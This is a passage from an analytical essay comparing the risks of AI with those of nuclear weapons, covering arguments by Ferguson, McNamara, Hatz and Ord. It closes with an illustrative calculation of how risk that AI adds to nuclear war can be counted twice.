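The comparison is useful because it draws attention to harm that builds up without a single dramatic event. Slow harm is not necessarily smaller, since famine after a nuclear war might kill far more people than the explosions. But the comparison does not explain how its examples would lead to catastrophe. Disinformation can weaken a democracy, but nobody has shown how it would kill hundreds of millions of people unless it helped to start a war. AI could also cause sudden harm, and if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, a comparison with sudden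 attack might fit better.

In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Ferguson (2026) argues that the AI race is worse than the nuclear one. He describes two barely controlled AI races, one among about five American companies and the other between the United States and China. He thinks the Cold War became more stable because governments developed a strategic doctrine and arms control, and that AI has neither. He also distrusts the people in charge, including company chiefs he considers dishonest or egotistical.

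Ferguson is right that the AI race has fewer restraints than the nuclear race had in its later decades, but the nuclear race has lost many of its own, including New START. A lack of rules also means only that nobody is managing a danger; it doesn't establish how large the danger is. To rank AI above nuclear weapons, Ferguson also needs a reason to think that an unmanaged AI race could do more harm than a nuclear war.

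### Is the nuclear comparison a false equivalence?

McNamara thinks nuclear history offers some lessons for AI but also some false equivalences. Governments own nuclear weapons and keep them under guard, while private companies lead AI development and may find that safety conflicts with profit. Scientists who advised on nuclear weapons mostly worked for governments, but many AI experts have a financial interest in the technology they assess.

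He still sees value in the nuclear taboo, the strong sense that using or acquiring nuclear weapons is shameful. A similar taboo might discourage the most dangerous uses of AI, but it would be harder to create because people would first have to agree on which uses those are. Even after the destruction of Hiroshima showed everyone what nuclear weapons could do, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took 25 years to come into force. AI has had no comparable event, and it may advance too quickly to allow 25 years for a response.

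Hatz finds that the comparison can help even where the two technologies differ. Nuclear history provides terms such as "deterrence" and "stability", makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and offers warnings. In the 1940s, for example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy, partly because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that froze the current American lead could fail for the same reason.

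Ord found that Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. He concluded that rivals of the leader in AI would probably stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work just before a breakthrough. That conclusion weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable lead would leave time to make AI safe.

These lessons are about how governments behave under pressure, and they hold reasonably well across different technologies. The comparison is much less useful for estimating the size of the risk. The number of people a warhead can kill is no basis for estimating how many an AI system might kill, and 81 years without nuclear war between the great powers do not show that people would control superintelligence equally well.

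### One war, counted twice

Separate totals for the two dangers can also mislead when AI contributes to a nuclear war. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* points out that even a small yearly risk of nuclear war builds up over time. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the yearly chance is 1 per cent without AI, about four times the 0.26 per cent that experts gave in the survey by Williams and colleagues. Over 25 years, that comes to about 22 per cent. If AI in warning systems and weapons raised the yearly chance to 1.2 per cent, the total would be about 26 per cent. Starting from the experts' figure, the same increase of a fifth would add only about one percentage point to the 25-year total.

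The extra four points count towards both dangers, because the war would require both nuclear weapons and AI. Suppose AI also has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in some other way over the same period.

| How an analyst counts the extra risk | Nuclear total | AI total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As nuclear risk | 26% | 5% | 31% |
| As AI risk | 22% | 9% | 31% |
| As both | 26% | 9% | 35% |
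| As neither | 22% | 5% | 27% |

The world is the same in every row. Even the sum of 31 per cent is slightly too high, because it double-counts the case in which both catastrophes happen. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 30 per cent.

Real estimates divide the risk differently. The tournament's nuclear question covered deaths from any "incidents involving nuclear weapons", whatever started them, so a war caused by faulty AI would count as nuclear. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* studies how AI affects existing dangers, including nuclear weapons. Adding an estimate of those effects to the tournament's nuclear figure could count the same war twice. If an AI estimate left out nuclear war and was added to a nuclear estimate based only on Cold War history, the total could omit the risk that AI adds to nuclear war.

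A better method is to ask how much the overall risk would fall if one danger disappeared. In the example, removing AI would cut it from about 30 to 22 per cent, and removing nuclear weapons would cut it to 5 per cent. The two reductions add up to more than 30 points because each includes the wars that require both AI and nuclear weapons. A government could remove the four points of risk from those wars by keeping unsafe AI out of its nuclear forces, without giving up its weapons or stopping AI development elsewhere.

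The same method can also account for ways AI makes nuclear war less likely. If better warning software prevented enough false alarms to lower the yearly chance from 1 to 0.8 per cent, the risk over 25 years would fall from about 22 to 18 per cent. An estimate of AI's net effect on the risk of nuclear war would have to subtract those four percentage points from any risk AI adds.
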